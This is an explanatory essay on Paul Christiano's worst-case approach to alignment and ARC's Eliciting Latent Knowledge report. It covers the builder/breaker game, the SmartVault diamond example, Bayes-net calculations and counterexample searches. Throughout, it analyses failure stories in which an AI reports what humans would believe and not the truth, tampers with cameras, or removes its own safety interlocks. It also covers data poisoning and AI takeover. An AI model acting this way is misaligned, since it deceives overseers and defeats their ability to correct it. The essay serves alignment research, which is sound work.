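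*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this attitude with that of a cryptographer who assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody does, but a method that works against this eavesdropper will also work in easier situations. If no method works, the cryptographer learns that people must stop the eavesdropping some other way. Similarly, some alignment researchers assume they have no tools for looking inside the model when they design training schemes, because they want schemes that don't rely on them. One comment on the post adds that a worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one.

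The first difference between the two standards is that W(K, A) has no exact boundary. A theorist can specify a graph completely by listing its nodes and edges, but too much happens in a world to specify it that way. Christiano accepts that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, and he expects it to make them harder to persuade of his approach. But he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph either. For example, the calculation for the two clusters didn't need a list of all 999,002 edges.

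That is a good reply about how much detail a case needs, but it doesn't settle which cases belong in the set. Anyone can check that the two clusters form a connected graph, but whether a world is plausible depends on what researchers know, so the set of plausible worlds changes over time. A discovery about how networks learn may remove some worlds, and a correction to something researchers thought they knew may put others back.

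### The loop in exact form

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, the programming technique with the same structure as Christiano's loop, avoids this problem because it starts from a precise condition. A programmer leaves a blank in a program and states what the finished program must do for every input. The computer then takes these steps:

1. Start with any candidate x and an empty set Y of counterexamples.
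2. Search for an input y on which the candidate fails. If there is none, stop, because the candidate is correct.
3. Otherwise, add y to Y.
4. Search for a new candidate that works on every input in Y, and return to step 2.

Course notes from the University of Washington include an example that takes two rounds. The computer must find a number c for which c × x = x + x for every x. There are no counterexamples at first, so any number will do, and the computer tries c = 0. It then finds that this fails for x = 1, where the answer should be 2. Only c = 2 works for x = 1, so the computer tries it next and finds no input on which it fails.

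The loop can also show that a task is impossible. Suppose the condition were c × x = x + 1. The counterexample x = 1 requires c = 2, but x = 2 requires 2c = 3. No number satisfies both, so step 4 fails and we don't need to check other inputs. The equivalent in Christiano's version is a set of failure stories that no single scheme could handle together, which is why he tries to merge his stories when he runs out of schemes.

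The technique requires a complete specification to check against. Often programmers don't have one, or it is too hard to write or impractical to check, so researchers have developed variants for those situations.

### No story found and no story possible

The second gap is between finding no failure story and showing that none is possible. Chamarthi and Manolios describe an automatic method for checking designs that produces a counterexample, a formal proof that the design meets its specification, or, if it finds neither, a summary of its analysis. People who search for failure stories and find none are in the third situation, because they have neither a counterexample nor a proof.

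One commenter realised only partway through Christiano's post that Christiano wanted a scheme for which nobody can think of a plausible failure, a weaker requirement than that no plausible failure exists. Christiano replied that the difference doesn't matter until researchers have such a scheme and start trying to explain why no failure story can exist. Their explanation might be a strong argument that the scheme is secure. If they can't find such an argument, he said, they have to keep looking for either one or a failure story, and should start giving applied work higher priority.

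The difference becomes important when people have to decide whether to rely on a scheme. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that a scheme has a plausible failure, and that a search would find such a failure half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the scheme has a failure is still

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

If the search succeeded 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.31. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for failure stories, because nobody has a complete list of failures to compare with the ones people find.

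Inventors can badly overestimate how well they have searched for flaws in their own designs. *AI safety mindset* includes the recollections of someone who devised an encryption scheme at college in the early 1970s. The scheme added a simple stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message, and the inventor believed that even government intelligence agencies couldn't crack it. Years later, the inventor found the same scheme in several introductory texts on cryptography. If the numbers come from a simple enough generator, an attacker who guesses part of the message can subtract it from the encrypted text to recover part of the stream, and may then be able to work out the rest.

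Both gaps appear in the five-level scale from the comments on Christiano's post. Worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia both accept a scheme once nobody can think of any more failures, and differ only in whether researchers count plausible failures or all possible ones. A security mindset also requires an argument that the scheme won't fail. The reader who proposed the scale associated this level with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but also saw traces of it in Christiano's method. The reader expected many AI labs to stop at naive alignment, and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to reach typical-case alignment. The proof about graphs goes further than all five levels because it doesn't depend on any premises about the world.

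### Excluding a story by assumption

A researcher who cannot find a contradiction in a failure story may still want to set it aside. The honest way to do this is to state an assumption that the story violates. Others can then look for evidence against the assumption and see which results depend on it. Others can do neither if the researcher just calls the story unrealistic.

Christiano's example, the strategy-stealing assumption, takes its name from an argument about games in which an extra move is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

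Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to competition between people and AI. He assumes that people who copy an unaligned AI's strategy would gain about as much influence over the long-run future as the AI would, if their group is of similar size. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can use it for whatever they turn out to want. The assumption rules out stories in which a scheme produces an aligned AI as capable as its rivals, but a careless developer's unaligned AI still takes control using a strategy that people can't copy. Without some assumption like this, a safe and competitive scheme wouldn't be enough.

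Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, thought the word "assumption" was misleading because Christiano seemed to be recommending that people work to make it true. He thought that would be a good plan only if it weren't too hard and if the resulting influence got people most of what they really want. Otherwise, it might be better to try something else, such as getting governments to prevent unaligned AIs from arising. Christiano replied that he meant something to assume for the sake of argument, as in "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome." Dai then asked whether that required a stronger assumption than the one in the post, since people could gain their share of influence and still end up with a bad outcome. Assumptions used in the loop need careful wording, because a loosely worded one may exclude stories that don't actually violate it.

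Dai also saw no reason to assume by default that strategy-stealing would succeed. An AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will also defer to the user's mistakes, and people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that he didn't mean preferences as narrow as wanting to start a car company because it sounds profitable. The user might instead ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it, without needing to know which resources were worth acquiring. He added that the assumption could also fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

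The argument from games works only if one player's gain is the other's loss. One critic illustrates this with a game in which player A can press a button, pass, or surrender to player B. If A passes, B has the same choices. A player who presses the button has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that neither player gets anything. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. A values winning at 3 and a win for B at 2, while B values winning at 3 and a win for A at 0.

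If A passes, B will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A's choices are therefore worth

- pressing: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- passing: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- surrendering: 2

and A surrenders. A could copy B's strategy of pressing, but A has more to lose if it goes wrong. The critic argues that technological races are not zero-sum either. If so, a result that relies on strategy-stealing may not cover a race against an AI that is willing to risk a catastrophe.

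### Assuming that an error is unlikely

Another commenter on the original post thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add assumptions. Machine learning researchers usually assume nothing about the function a model has to learn. For an agent, that function includes how its environment behaves, so they hesitate to assume even that the environment contains a powerful body overseeing the agent. The commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which limit its capabilities in specific ways to help people keep control.

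These interlocks did not exclude every failure story. In one remaining story, the agent considers actions that would remove the interlocks from its own computer. Its predictor wrongly predicts that the computer will remain untouched, and also predicts that these actions will produce more paperclips than any others. The commenter proposed assuming that this error is very unlikely and supporting the assumption with simulations and real experiments. Would Christiano's method allow the story to be ruled out this way?

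Under the rules of the loop as Christiano states them, assuming that the error is unlikely would not exclude the failure story. A stated assumption excludes a story by contradicting it, and an unlikely error can still happen. The commenter would have to defend the claim that the error never happens, or else accept some remaining risk, as probabilistic versions of the game do, and give up the requirement that the scheme be safe in every plausible world.

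Even if people accept some risk, they need to know whether anything is searching for rare failures. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that gradient descent isn't searching for harmful models. If harmful models are rare among those it might find, training will probably produce a harmless one. But a misaligned AI choosing its actions may look for the rare harmful one that its overseers would miss.

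A planner can cause a similar problem without hostile intent, because it looks for the plan with the best predicted result. Suppose the predictor greatly overrates one plan in a million, and the planner considers ten million. It will come across about ten overrated plans and may well choose one. Experiments on a few thousand ordinary plans would probably miss the error. To support the commenter's assumption, researchers would have to test the predictor on the plans the planner selects.

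Small risks also add up. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. The post describes this as an unlikely route to disaster but suggests there are probably 100 others about as plausible. If each of those 100 independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A researcher who dismissed each story as unlikely could therefore end up with a scheme that would probably fail.

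### The comparison with cryptography

Early cryptography is Christiano's best precedent for working with a vague standard. In his account, researchers began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. For example, an eavesdropper who couldn't read an encrypted message might still be able to tell that it was the same as yesterday's. These stories gradually led to exact definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an attacker with realistic computing power learn nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form, except perhaps its length.

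Cryptographers often state this as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encrypted form of one of them, chosen at random, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker, the quantity

|Pr(correct guess) − 1/2|

is negligible, which means roughly that it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. Consider a scheme in which anyone can encrypt a message and the same message always produces the same result. The attacker can encrypt both messages, compare them with the one received, and win every time. A secure scheme of this kind therefore has to use some randomness.

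The cryptographic definition covers every efficient attacker, so nobody has to think of each way information might leak. Alignment has no comparable definition of deceiving people or resisting correction, though ARC later looked for exact definitions of related ideas. Christiano notes that cryptographers still sometimes return to informal stories when they need a new definition. He concedes that most of theoretical computer science moves past this stage quickly. But he thinks this is partly a matter of taste in the field, and alignment may not have taken unusually long given how few people work on it in his way.

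One commenter asked why the comparison hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had the commenter. Systems with security proofs can still have serious flaws, because a proof applies only to a simplified model of the system and rests on assumptions. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the assumption that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. Even in cryptography, people accept this assumption mainly because nobody has found an efficient method, though the problem is exact and many experts have worked on it. Even if the assumption is true, someone could still steal a private key.

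Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where people's analyses were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But he strongly expected that theorists had already described hypothetical attacks on the flawed systems the commenter had in mind, if those systems had received any formal scrutiny. In his experience, such attacks are usually easy to think of, and people don't make security a high priority. He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. He guessed that someone already knew of an important weakness in its security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

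If Christiano is right, the cryptographic record supports searching for failure stories, because people can find attacks that a proof leaves out. But he offered this as an expectation and didn't go through the cases. The search also helps only if developers act on the stories. Christiano also wasn't sure that the two problems behave alike, because cryptographers defend against attackers who already exist, while alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary.

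He wouldn't rely on proofs alone in any case. Before using a scheme whose failure would be catastrophic, he would want researchers to prove what properties they can and show how the system could fail if their key claims were wrong. He would also want them to test it on inputs designed to make it misbehave, and to make the training as bad as the conditions of their safety argument allow. If the system failed under those conditions, the argument would have to contain a mistake.

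## The rules for a counterexample in the ELK report

Christiano's 2021 post describes a routine in which one researcher both proposes schemes and attacks them. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues split this work between two roles. A builder proposes a training scheme and defends it, and a breaker looks for a failure story against it. A story that survives the builder's challenge is a counterexample and defeats the scheme. The report introduces the rules through a running example about a diamond.

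### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its sensors, locks and other machinery are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs them. The owner can only watch the room through a camera. A network called the predictor uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's camera story, the AI picks the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly. It may therefore choose a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that makes the camera show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

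The designers want to catch such plans by asking the AI about them. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. The designers therefore add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's calculations about what is happening and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A truthful "no" is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody can follow how the theft worked.

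Training the reporter is difficult because people would often give wrong answers in the cases that matter most. The baseline scheme therefore uses only questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault during training, so people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is obvious. The designers hope that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words seems the most natural way to answer.

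### A small Bayes net

To defeat the baseline, the breaker needs a test case, which is a hypothetical situation that specifies how the model works internally. In the report's test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of facts about the world, called nodes, with arrows showing which facts depend directly on which others. Each node has a table of how probable its values are, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs.

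Take a net with four nodes:

- A, the action sequence
- T, whether the plan tampers with the camera so that it shows a diamond no matter what
- D, whether the diamond is still in the room
- V, whether the video shows a diamond

Arrows run from A to T and D, and from T and D to V, so

Pr(T, D, V | A) = Pr(T | A) × Pr(D | A) × Pr(V | T, D)

The video shows a diamond if the diamond is there, the plan tampers with the camera, or both. Otherwise it shows an empty pedestal.

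Suppose a skilled thief is on the way and the AI is considering a complicated plan. The predictor gives the plan a 99% chance of tampering with the camera and, separately, a 10% chance of keeping the diamond in the room. The test case assumes that people think in Bayes nets too. Let the human's net have the same nodes and arrows, and the same 10% for the diamond. But the human sees nothing suspicious in the plan and gives tampering a chance of only 0.1%. There are four possible outcomes:

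| Plan tampers with camera? | Diamond in room? | Video shows | Predictor's probability | Human's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Diamond | 0.099 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | No | Diamond | 0.891 | 0.0009 |
| No | Yes | Diamond | 0.001 | 0.0999 |
| No | No | Empty pedestal | 0.009 | 0.8991 |

The predictor assigns probability 0.991 to the video showing a diamond. Someone asks the reporter whether the diamond is really in the room.

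The direct translator is the reporter the designers want. It takes the predictor's own view of the situation and puts it in human terms. Only the top three rows fit a video with a diamond in it, so its answer is

(0.099 + 0.001) / 0.991 ≈ 0.10

It reports that the diamond is probably gone. If someone asks whether the plan tampers with the camera, it gives a probability of 0.990 / 0.991, or about 99.9%.

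The human simulator is the reporter they fear. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe:

(0.0001 + 0.0999) / 0.1009 ≈ 0.99

The reporter says that the diamond is almost certainly safe and puts the chance of tampering at about 1%. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's later call for solutions, says that this reporter "correctly translates the observations" from one net to the other. It then errs by filling in everything behind the observations as a person would.

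In this example the direct translator only has to copy numbers, because both nets have the same nodes. Usually it would have to do more. The human's net might have one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for what is at each point in space. The direct translator would then have to search the points for the diamond and work out which of the human's descriptions fits its location. Christiano and colleagues have no general account of what a correct translation is or why one should exist, but they only need test cases in which the right answer is clear.

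### Why the training data can't separate them

If the video shows a diamond, either net gives the probability that the diamond is in the room as

q / (q + (1 − q)t)

where q is the chance that the plan keeps the diamond there and t is the chance that it tampers with the camera. The two reporters therefore agree whenever the predictor and the human agree on q and t. They do agree in training, because people understand all the plans there. Three possible training cases are shown below, followed by the complicated plan.

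| Plan | q | t (predictor) | t (human) | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door in time | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | Diamond | 100% | 100% |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Empty pedestal | 0% | 0% |
| Hold a photo of the diamond up to the camera | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Diamond | 10% | 10% |
| The complicated plan | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.001 | Diamond | 10% | 99% |

Adding more examples of obvious tampering doesn't help, because a simulated person notices obvious tampering too. Adding the complicated plan would make things worse, because a person would label the diamond as safe and training would then favour the human simulator.

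The two reporters have the same loss on the training data, so the loss doesn't favor the honest one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. They don't claim it would find the human simulator, but they consider the uncertainty enough reason to look for either an argument that the scheme won't fail or a different scheme.

The ELK report also gives up an easier way for the breaker to win. If people make even one mistake in the training labels, the human simulator can copy it and score better than the direct translator. The report mostly assumes that there are no mistakes, on the grounds that several ways to reduce them look promising. For example, designers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is better. The report also predicts that a scheme that reliably finds the honest reporter with perfect data would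 tolerate a few errors.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves theorems about both situations. They cover any mechanism that evaluates answers, human or not, and the paper calls the bad outcome an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by telling the truth. The result is weaker if the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere. In that case, a training method indifferent between equally capable agents *may* produce an evaluation simulator.

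That possibility is enough for the breaker. The builder can respond by finding a method that isn't indifferent, and several of the later schemes in the ELK report are attempts at this. The proofs also assume that the AI and the people have the same set of variables, as in the four-node net, so they leave out the problem of translating between different concepts.

Researchers still use the two names. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses them to describe the problem, then proposes training language models under several strengths of oversight in the hope that the models will learn what an ideal evaluator would want.

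### The order of moves

A round of the game has five steps. In the baseline round they were as follows:

1. The builder proposes a scheme: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case: the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will find in that case: the direct translator.
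4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another scheme. In practice, the builder often gets to revise the desired reporter first, perhaps using an idea from the bad one.

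Step 3 keeps the game fair to the builder by showing that an honest reporter could exist in the test case, so the scheme is failing at a task that can be done. A case with no good reporter would be evidence that the whole problem is insoluble, and we would learn little from it about any one scheme.

In step 5, the builder can ask for more details until the scenario contradicts itself, or accept the scenario and argue that training would find the desired reporter after all. Because of this second defence, a bad reporter needs more than a good score in training to serve as a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". It would fit any data from 2021 perfectly, but they don't use such counterexamples because they think realistic regularisation would deal with them. Regularisation means adjusting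 training to favour some solutions, usually simpler ones, over others that fit the data equally well. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because imitating the people who wrote the labels is a natural way to predict the labels.

### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer isn't automatically a failure to report knowledge, since the model may have misunderstood the question or made an honest mistake. The breaker has to show three things:

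- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- **Its answer is unambiguously wrong.** This usually requires a question about something concrete that people easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They don't have to understand how it left.
- **It knows that its answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

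The four-node net shows how the last condition works. The predictor gave the diamond video a probability of 0.991. Using the human's view of the plan, it would have given only 0.1009. A common loss function for predictions is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. When the camera shows a diamond, the predictor's loss is about 0.009, but with the human's view it would have been about 2.29. The predictor does well because it represents the tampering, so when the reporter denies the tampering, it is hard to argue that the predictor doesn't know about it.

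This is close to one of seven informal signs of knowledge in an appendix to the ELK report, which is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and the model gets a lower loss because of it. Christiano and colleagues don't offer the seven signs as a definition, and they don't expect a formal one until someone solves the problem. If a breaker produced a case with all seven signs, the builder could still try to argue that the model didn't really know. The authors leave the final decision to human judgement. They find this unsatisfying but say it makes little difference for now, because existing schemes fail in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knows.

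### Why border cases don't count

If someone takes the diamond and leaves a fake, that is clearly theft, even if nobody can detect it. Now suppose someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. There is still a diamond on the pedestal, but it is hard to say whether it is the one the owner put there. The reporter's answer that the diamond is safe would not be unambiguously wrong, so the breaker can't use this case as a counterexample.

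A counterexample based on the slow replacement would start an argument about what "the diamond" means, which wouldn't help anyone design a better scheme. Christiano and colleagues also think that a scheme with only debatable failures would be very promising. They call the problem of avoiding only the clear-cut failures the narrow version of ELK, and suspect that solving it may be enough to use AI safely. If things are going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, so something has already gone wrong if that is debatable.

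A borderline case can become clear if someone asks a different question. In another of the report's examples, someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. People may disagree about whether it is the same chair afterwards, but it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. It is often more useful to ask why things look normal, and that question usually has a clearer answer than whether an object is still the same one.

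In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, two readers questioned whether facts can be unambiguous. One of them, Charlie Steiner, argued that a property like being "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world, not just on the diamond itself. He expected trouble if anything was optimising for cases where the details of the human concept matter. A planner that searches for highly rated outcomes might do that. Schemes that fail in clear cases would still fail if he is right, but a builder's victory would mean less, since a scheme could pass every clear case and still be open to exploitation in the unclear ones.

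Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, said that it could be unambiguous whether the room contains a diamond even if people couldn't tell from any set of observations, perhaps because tiny robots were filtering what they saw. Ramana Kumar doubted this, since people might disable the robots first and then look. One of the authors replied that it is easy to imagine simple universes where the diamond has clearly stayed or gone, yet nothing a person could do would reveal which. The author admitted to having no precise definition of "no ambiguity", and felt more comfortable using such notions to judge a particular counterexample than defining them formally, though precise definitions might still help find a solution.

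### "Regardless of how likely that is"

Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be a messy mixture of methods, not one large Bayes net, though some of the methods may resemble inference in one. They defend the Bayes net test case on the grounds that it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The scheme must work if the predictor happens to be a Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is".

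This may be a lower bar than Christiano set in his 2021 post. He accepted very unlikely stories there too, but they had to fit everything he knew, including much that is neither logic nor physics. Suppose researchers discovered that gradient descent never produces anything like a Bayes net. A story in which it did would then contradict a known fact about machine learning and fail the 2021 test. Taken literally, the rule in the ELK report would still allow the story, because such a network wouldn't break any physical law. Read that way, the rule is close to the standard that one reader of the 2021 post called ordinary paranoia.

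The predictor meets both standards, so it doesn't show which one the ELK report actually applies. The report also says that Bayes nets seem a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time.

The assumption that people reason with Bayes nets is more revealing, because much is already known about human thought. In the comments on ARC's announcement, a reader asked why this assumption was reasonable. Xu answered that the authors don't think real humans are likely to use Bayes nets. Ajeya Cotra, another author, said that she saw the assumption as an extension of worst-case thinking. A world whose inhabitants did reason this way would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and she wouldn't want alignment to fail there. This goes further than the 2021 post, because the test case can now be a world with different inhabitants, not just a way our own world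 might turn out. Cotra was speaking only for herself, though, and added that some human thinking may well resemble inference in a Bayes net.

Elsewhere in the report, Christiano and colleagues use "plausible" in ways that are closer to the 2021 post, or looser:

- When they discuss a later scheme, they call it implausible that a reporter could do exact inference in the human's net, because the real world contains problems such as working out what an encrypted message says. This excludes a story because of what people know about the difficulty of computation.
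- They call it plausible that gradient descent can learn some things more cheaply than people and their AI assistants can. A footnote explains that this "superficially looks plausible" and that a builder could still refute it with a good argument. That matches Christiano's rule that a story is plausible until proven implausible.
- In an appendix, they call it plausible "(though still <50%)" that they could improve some of their methods enough to force a bad reporter to learn direct translation. Here the word is a rough estimate of likelihood.

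The breaker therefore seems to have great freedom only in choosing how the predictor and the people think. The story's claims about what training would produce in that setting, and how much computation it would take, still have to fit what is known.

The builder can also object that a test case is unrealistic, but only by naming something specific that it leaves out. For example, the report's model of human learning is very simple. If a scheme relied on a feature of real learning that the model lacks, the builder could demand a new test case that includes it. One of the report's authors said in the comments that builders may use human abilities that a Bayes net doesn't capture well, and that some of ARC's own schemes do, for instance by having people learn from experiments.

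The breaker can also add complications. Cotra explained that the builder is free to concentrate on Bayes nets because the breaker chose that case. If the builder solves it, the breaker can return with something harder, and the authors hope that after many rounds it will become very difficult to find another counterexample. They start with simple cases because it is easy to see what an honest reporter should do in them. In another exchange, one author agreed that tampering that never leaves any sign seemed pretty unrealistic and that more realistic tampering should be much easier to catch, but still preferred clean counterexamples because people can analyse them without having to settle how real systems behave.

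### Vague stories and precise ones

Most of the stories in the ELK report are vague. The report doesn't specify the vault's machinery or how a thief would get past it. It allows this as long as any story can be made more precise if someone asks, and compares it to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it. If a vague counterexample has no precise version, the report takes that as a sign of trusting intuition too far. The same condition applies to the builder's schemes.

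The report's most precise example replaces the vault with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules are the complete physics of the imaginary world. People there see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.

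The predictor knows the rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that don't match the counts so far, and uses the rest to predict future counts. People think in terms of a short list of objects, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally. They infer its presence from the way the counts change. This object is really a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

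Suppose someone asks whether there is a glider at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the pattern of cells that makes a glider appears there. The human simulator works out the counts from each history, then calculates how likely a person who saw those counts would think a glider was. The two can disagree when a different arrangement of cells gives the same counts as a glider, but the cells determine which answer is right. The reply to Kumar refers to this kind of simple universe, and the ELK report uses it again when considering whether training could favour the simpler or faster reporter.

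Even this version isn't completely precise. The ELK report gives it as short pieces of code, but several functions, including those for the predictor's and the human's initial beliefs, contain only a comment describing what they should do. The code for human inference also starts from the predictor's initial beliefs, where it evidently should use the human's. This mistake doesn't affect the argument, but a reader can notice it only because the story is written as code.

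## How plausibility decided each round of the ELK report

The baseline scheme failed because the direct translator and the human simulator gave the same answers throughout training. Christiano and colleagues then try eight more schemes. In three, they look for training data on which the two reporters would answer differently. In the other five, they accept that the answers may match and penalise the reporter for how it works internally. The breaker wins every round, but each win depends on a different judgement about what is plausible, and the authors trust some of these judgements much more than others.

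### A human operator who plays tricks

In the baseline, people watch the video and label what happened. In the next scheme, a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. The operator knows when a plan tampers with the camera, so the labels can be right even when a watcher would be wrong.

The ELK report describes a case in which a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on number 9. A watcher thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets this wrong and has a higher loss. If watchers think of three vulnerabilities at random, they miss the operator's choice 97% of the time, so such cases should be easy to produce.

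The breaker first considers a reporter that does perfect inference in the human's Bayes net, like a watcher who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. This reporter would always understand the operator's plan, because the plan came from human ideas. But perfect inference would take far too much computation for any real system, so the breaker turns to a reporter that does the best inference it can.

This weaker reporter makes mistakes, so the breaker has to show that they don't matter in training. Suppose the operator uses vulnerability 9 and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video. The ELK report argues that the predictor must have identified the vulnerability, and that a reporter doing its best would then identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. On this argument, no training example favours the direct translator.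 The report acknowledges skipping some subtleties, which come up again when it penalises slow reporters.

After training, the SmartVault AI may use a trick that people lack the concepts to understand. For example, it might corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look innocent to a person. The direct translator would report this, but the best-effort reporter wouldn't.

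One possible objection is that the reporter learned to predict operators' labels, and an operator who used this attack would surely know about it. The ELK report answers that a human operator would probably have found the attack by chance and been as surprised as everyone else. The report says this isn't really the most likely explanation of such a plan, but calls it a very plausible way for the reporter to generalise, because the reporter would never have seen anything so improbable in training. The most likely explanation might be even worse, for instance that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

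### Giving the operator better science

The transistor attack works because people don't know the physics, so the next scheme uses AI assistants to teach them. Christiano and colleagues concede a lot to the builder by assuming that methods such as debate and iterated amplification produce assistants that do science well and describe the results honestly. The operator can then play tricks that depend on the new knowledge, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts will get them wrong.

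The counterexample concerns the cost of training. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, while people learn through arguments, observations and experiments. There is no particular reason to expect both methods to yield the same knowledge with the same effort. The ELK report compares a more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. According to the report, the second would very plausibly cost significantly more to train.

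If teaching people everything the predictor knows takes much more computation than training the predictor did, the scheme isn't competitive. If the designers stop when the budget runs out, the predictor may still know things that people don't. The bad reporter then does its best inference in the most advanced model that people reached.

The authors call this claim about efficiency only superficially plausible. To refute it, a builder would have to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The authors don't see how to show this, because whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a certain fact in a certain way, the breaker can answer "no" without contradicting earlier answers. The comparison with AlphaFold appeals to intuition, so the counterexample stands mainly because nobody has refuted it.

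It also depends on the requirement that the scheme be competitive. When a reader asked whether the scheme would work if cost didn't matter, ARC guessed that it would still fail without a lot more work, but for less obvious reasons and with weirder counterexamples.

The same requirement rules out another reader's suggestion, which was to train the predictor to think in human concepts. The best way to make predictions may be incomprehensible to people, and a developer who allowed it would then have the better predictor. Developers have more freedom to change the reporter. If it costs a tenth as much to train as the predictor, doubling its cost adds only another tenth of the predictor's cost. The later schemes therefore don't change the predictor.

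### When the best model leaves out human concepts

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science, perhaps people can adopt what it finds. Imitative generalization searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that lets people make the best predictions. The builder hopes this change will add facts about transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" as they were. An operator could then use the improved net to run the vault and label the videos.

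The breaker replies with an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of basic concepts a model uses to describe the world. The net that predicts best may drop the human concepts, or keep the words but change their meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have a net that predicts the video, but they couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano's 2021 story about atoms led to the same difficulty.

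Christiano and colleagues find some versions of this more plausible than others. They consider an AI that thinks in atoms, where people think in solid objects, a useful picture but not a very likely case. If it did happen, they think ordinary science might well keep up with gradient descent, and the right translation would probably be easy to pick out. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do, and predict events from principles of sociology without reference to any individual's beliefs.

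The ELK report's main concern is messy mismatches, in which the AI's thinking doesn't divide into concepts a person would recognise. Its example is the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. Such models might think mostly in human concepts that nobody had found yet, or partly in alien ways with no short explanation. The report calls the first, more optimistic view plausible too, but says that nobody knows enough to be confident in it. Because a scheme has to work in both cases, the breaker only needs the pessimistic one to be plausible.

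The problem may still be soluble despite this mismatch, because people may be able to understand a net that they couldn't have discovered within the budget. The ELK report gives the example of aliens handing us the code of a simulation in which we live. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of the code correspond to familiar things might take only a few. The right correspondence might seem obvious once somebody found it. But to train a reporter this way, the designers need to say how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net the breaker might choose. Otherwise the search may find the human simulator again.

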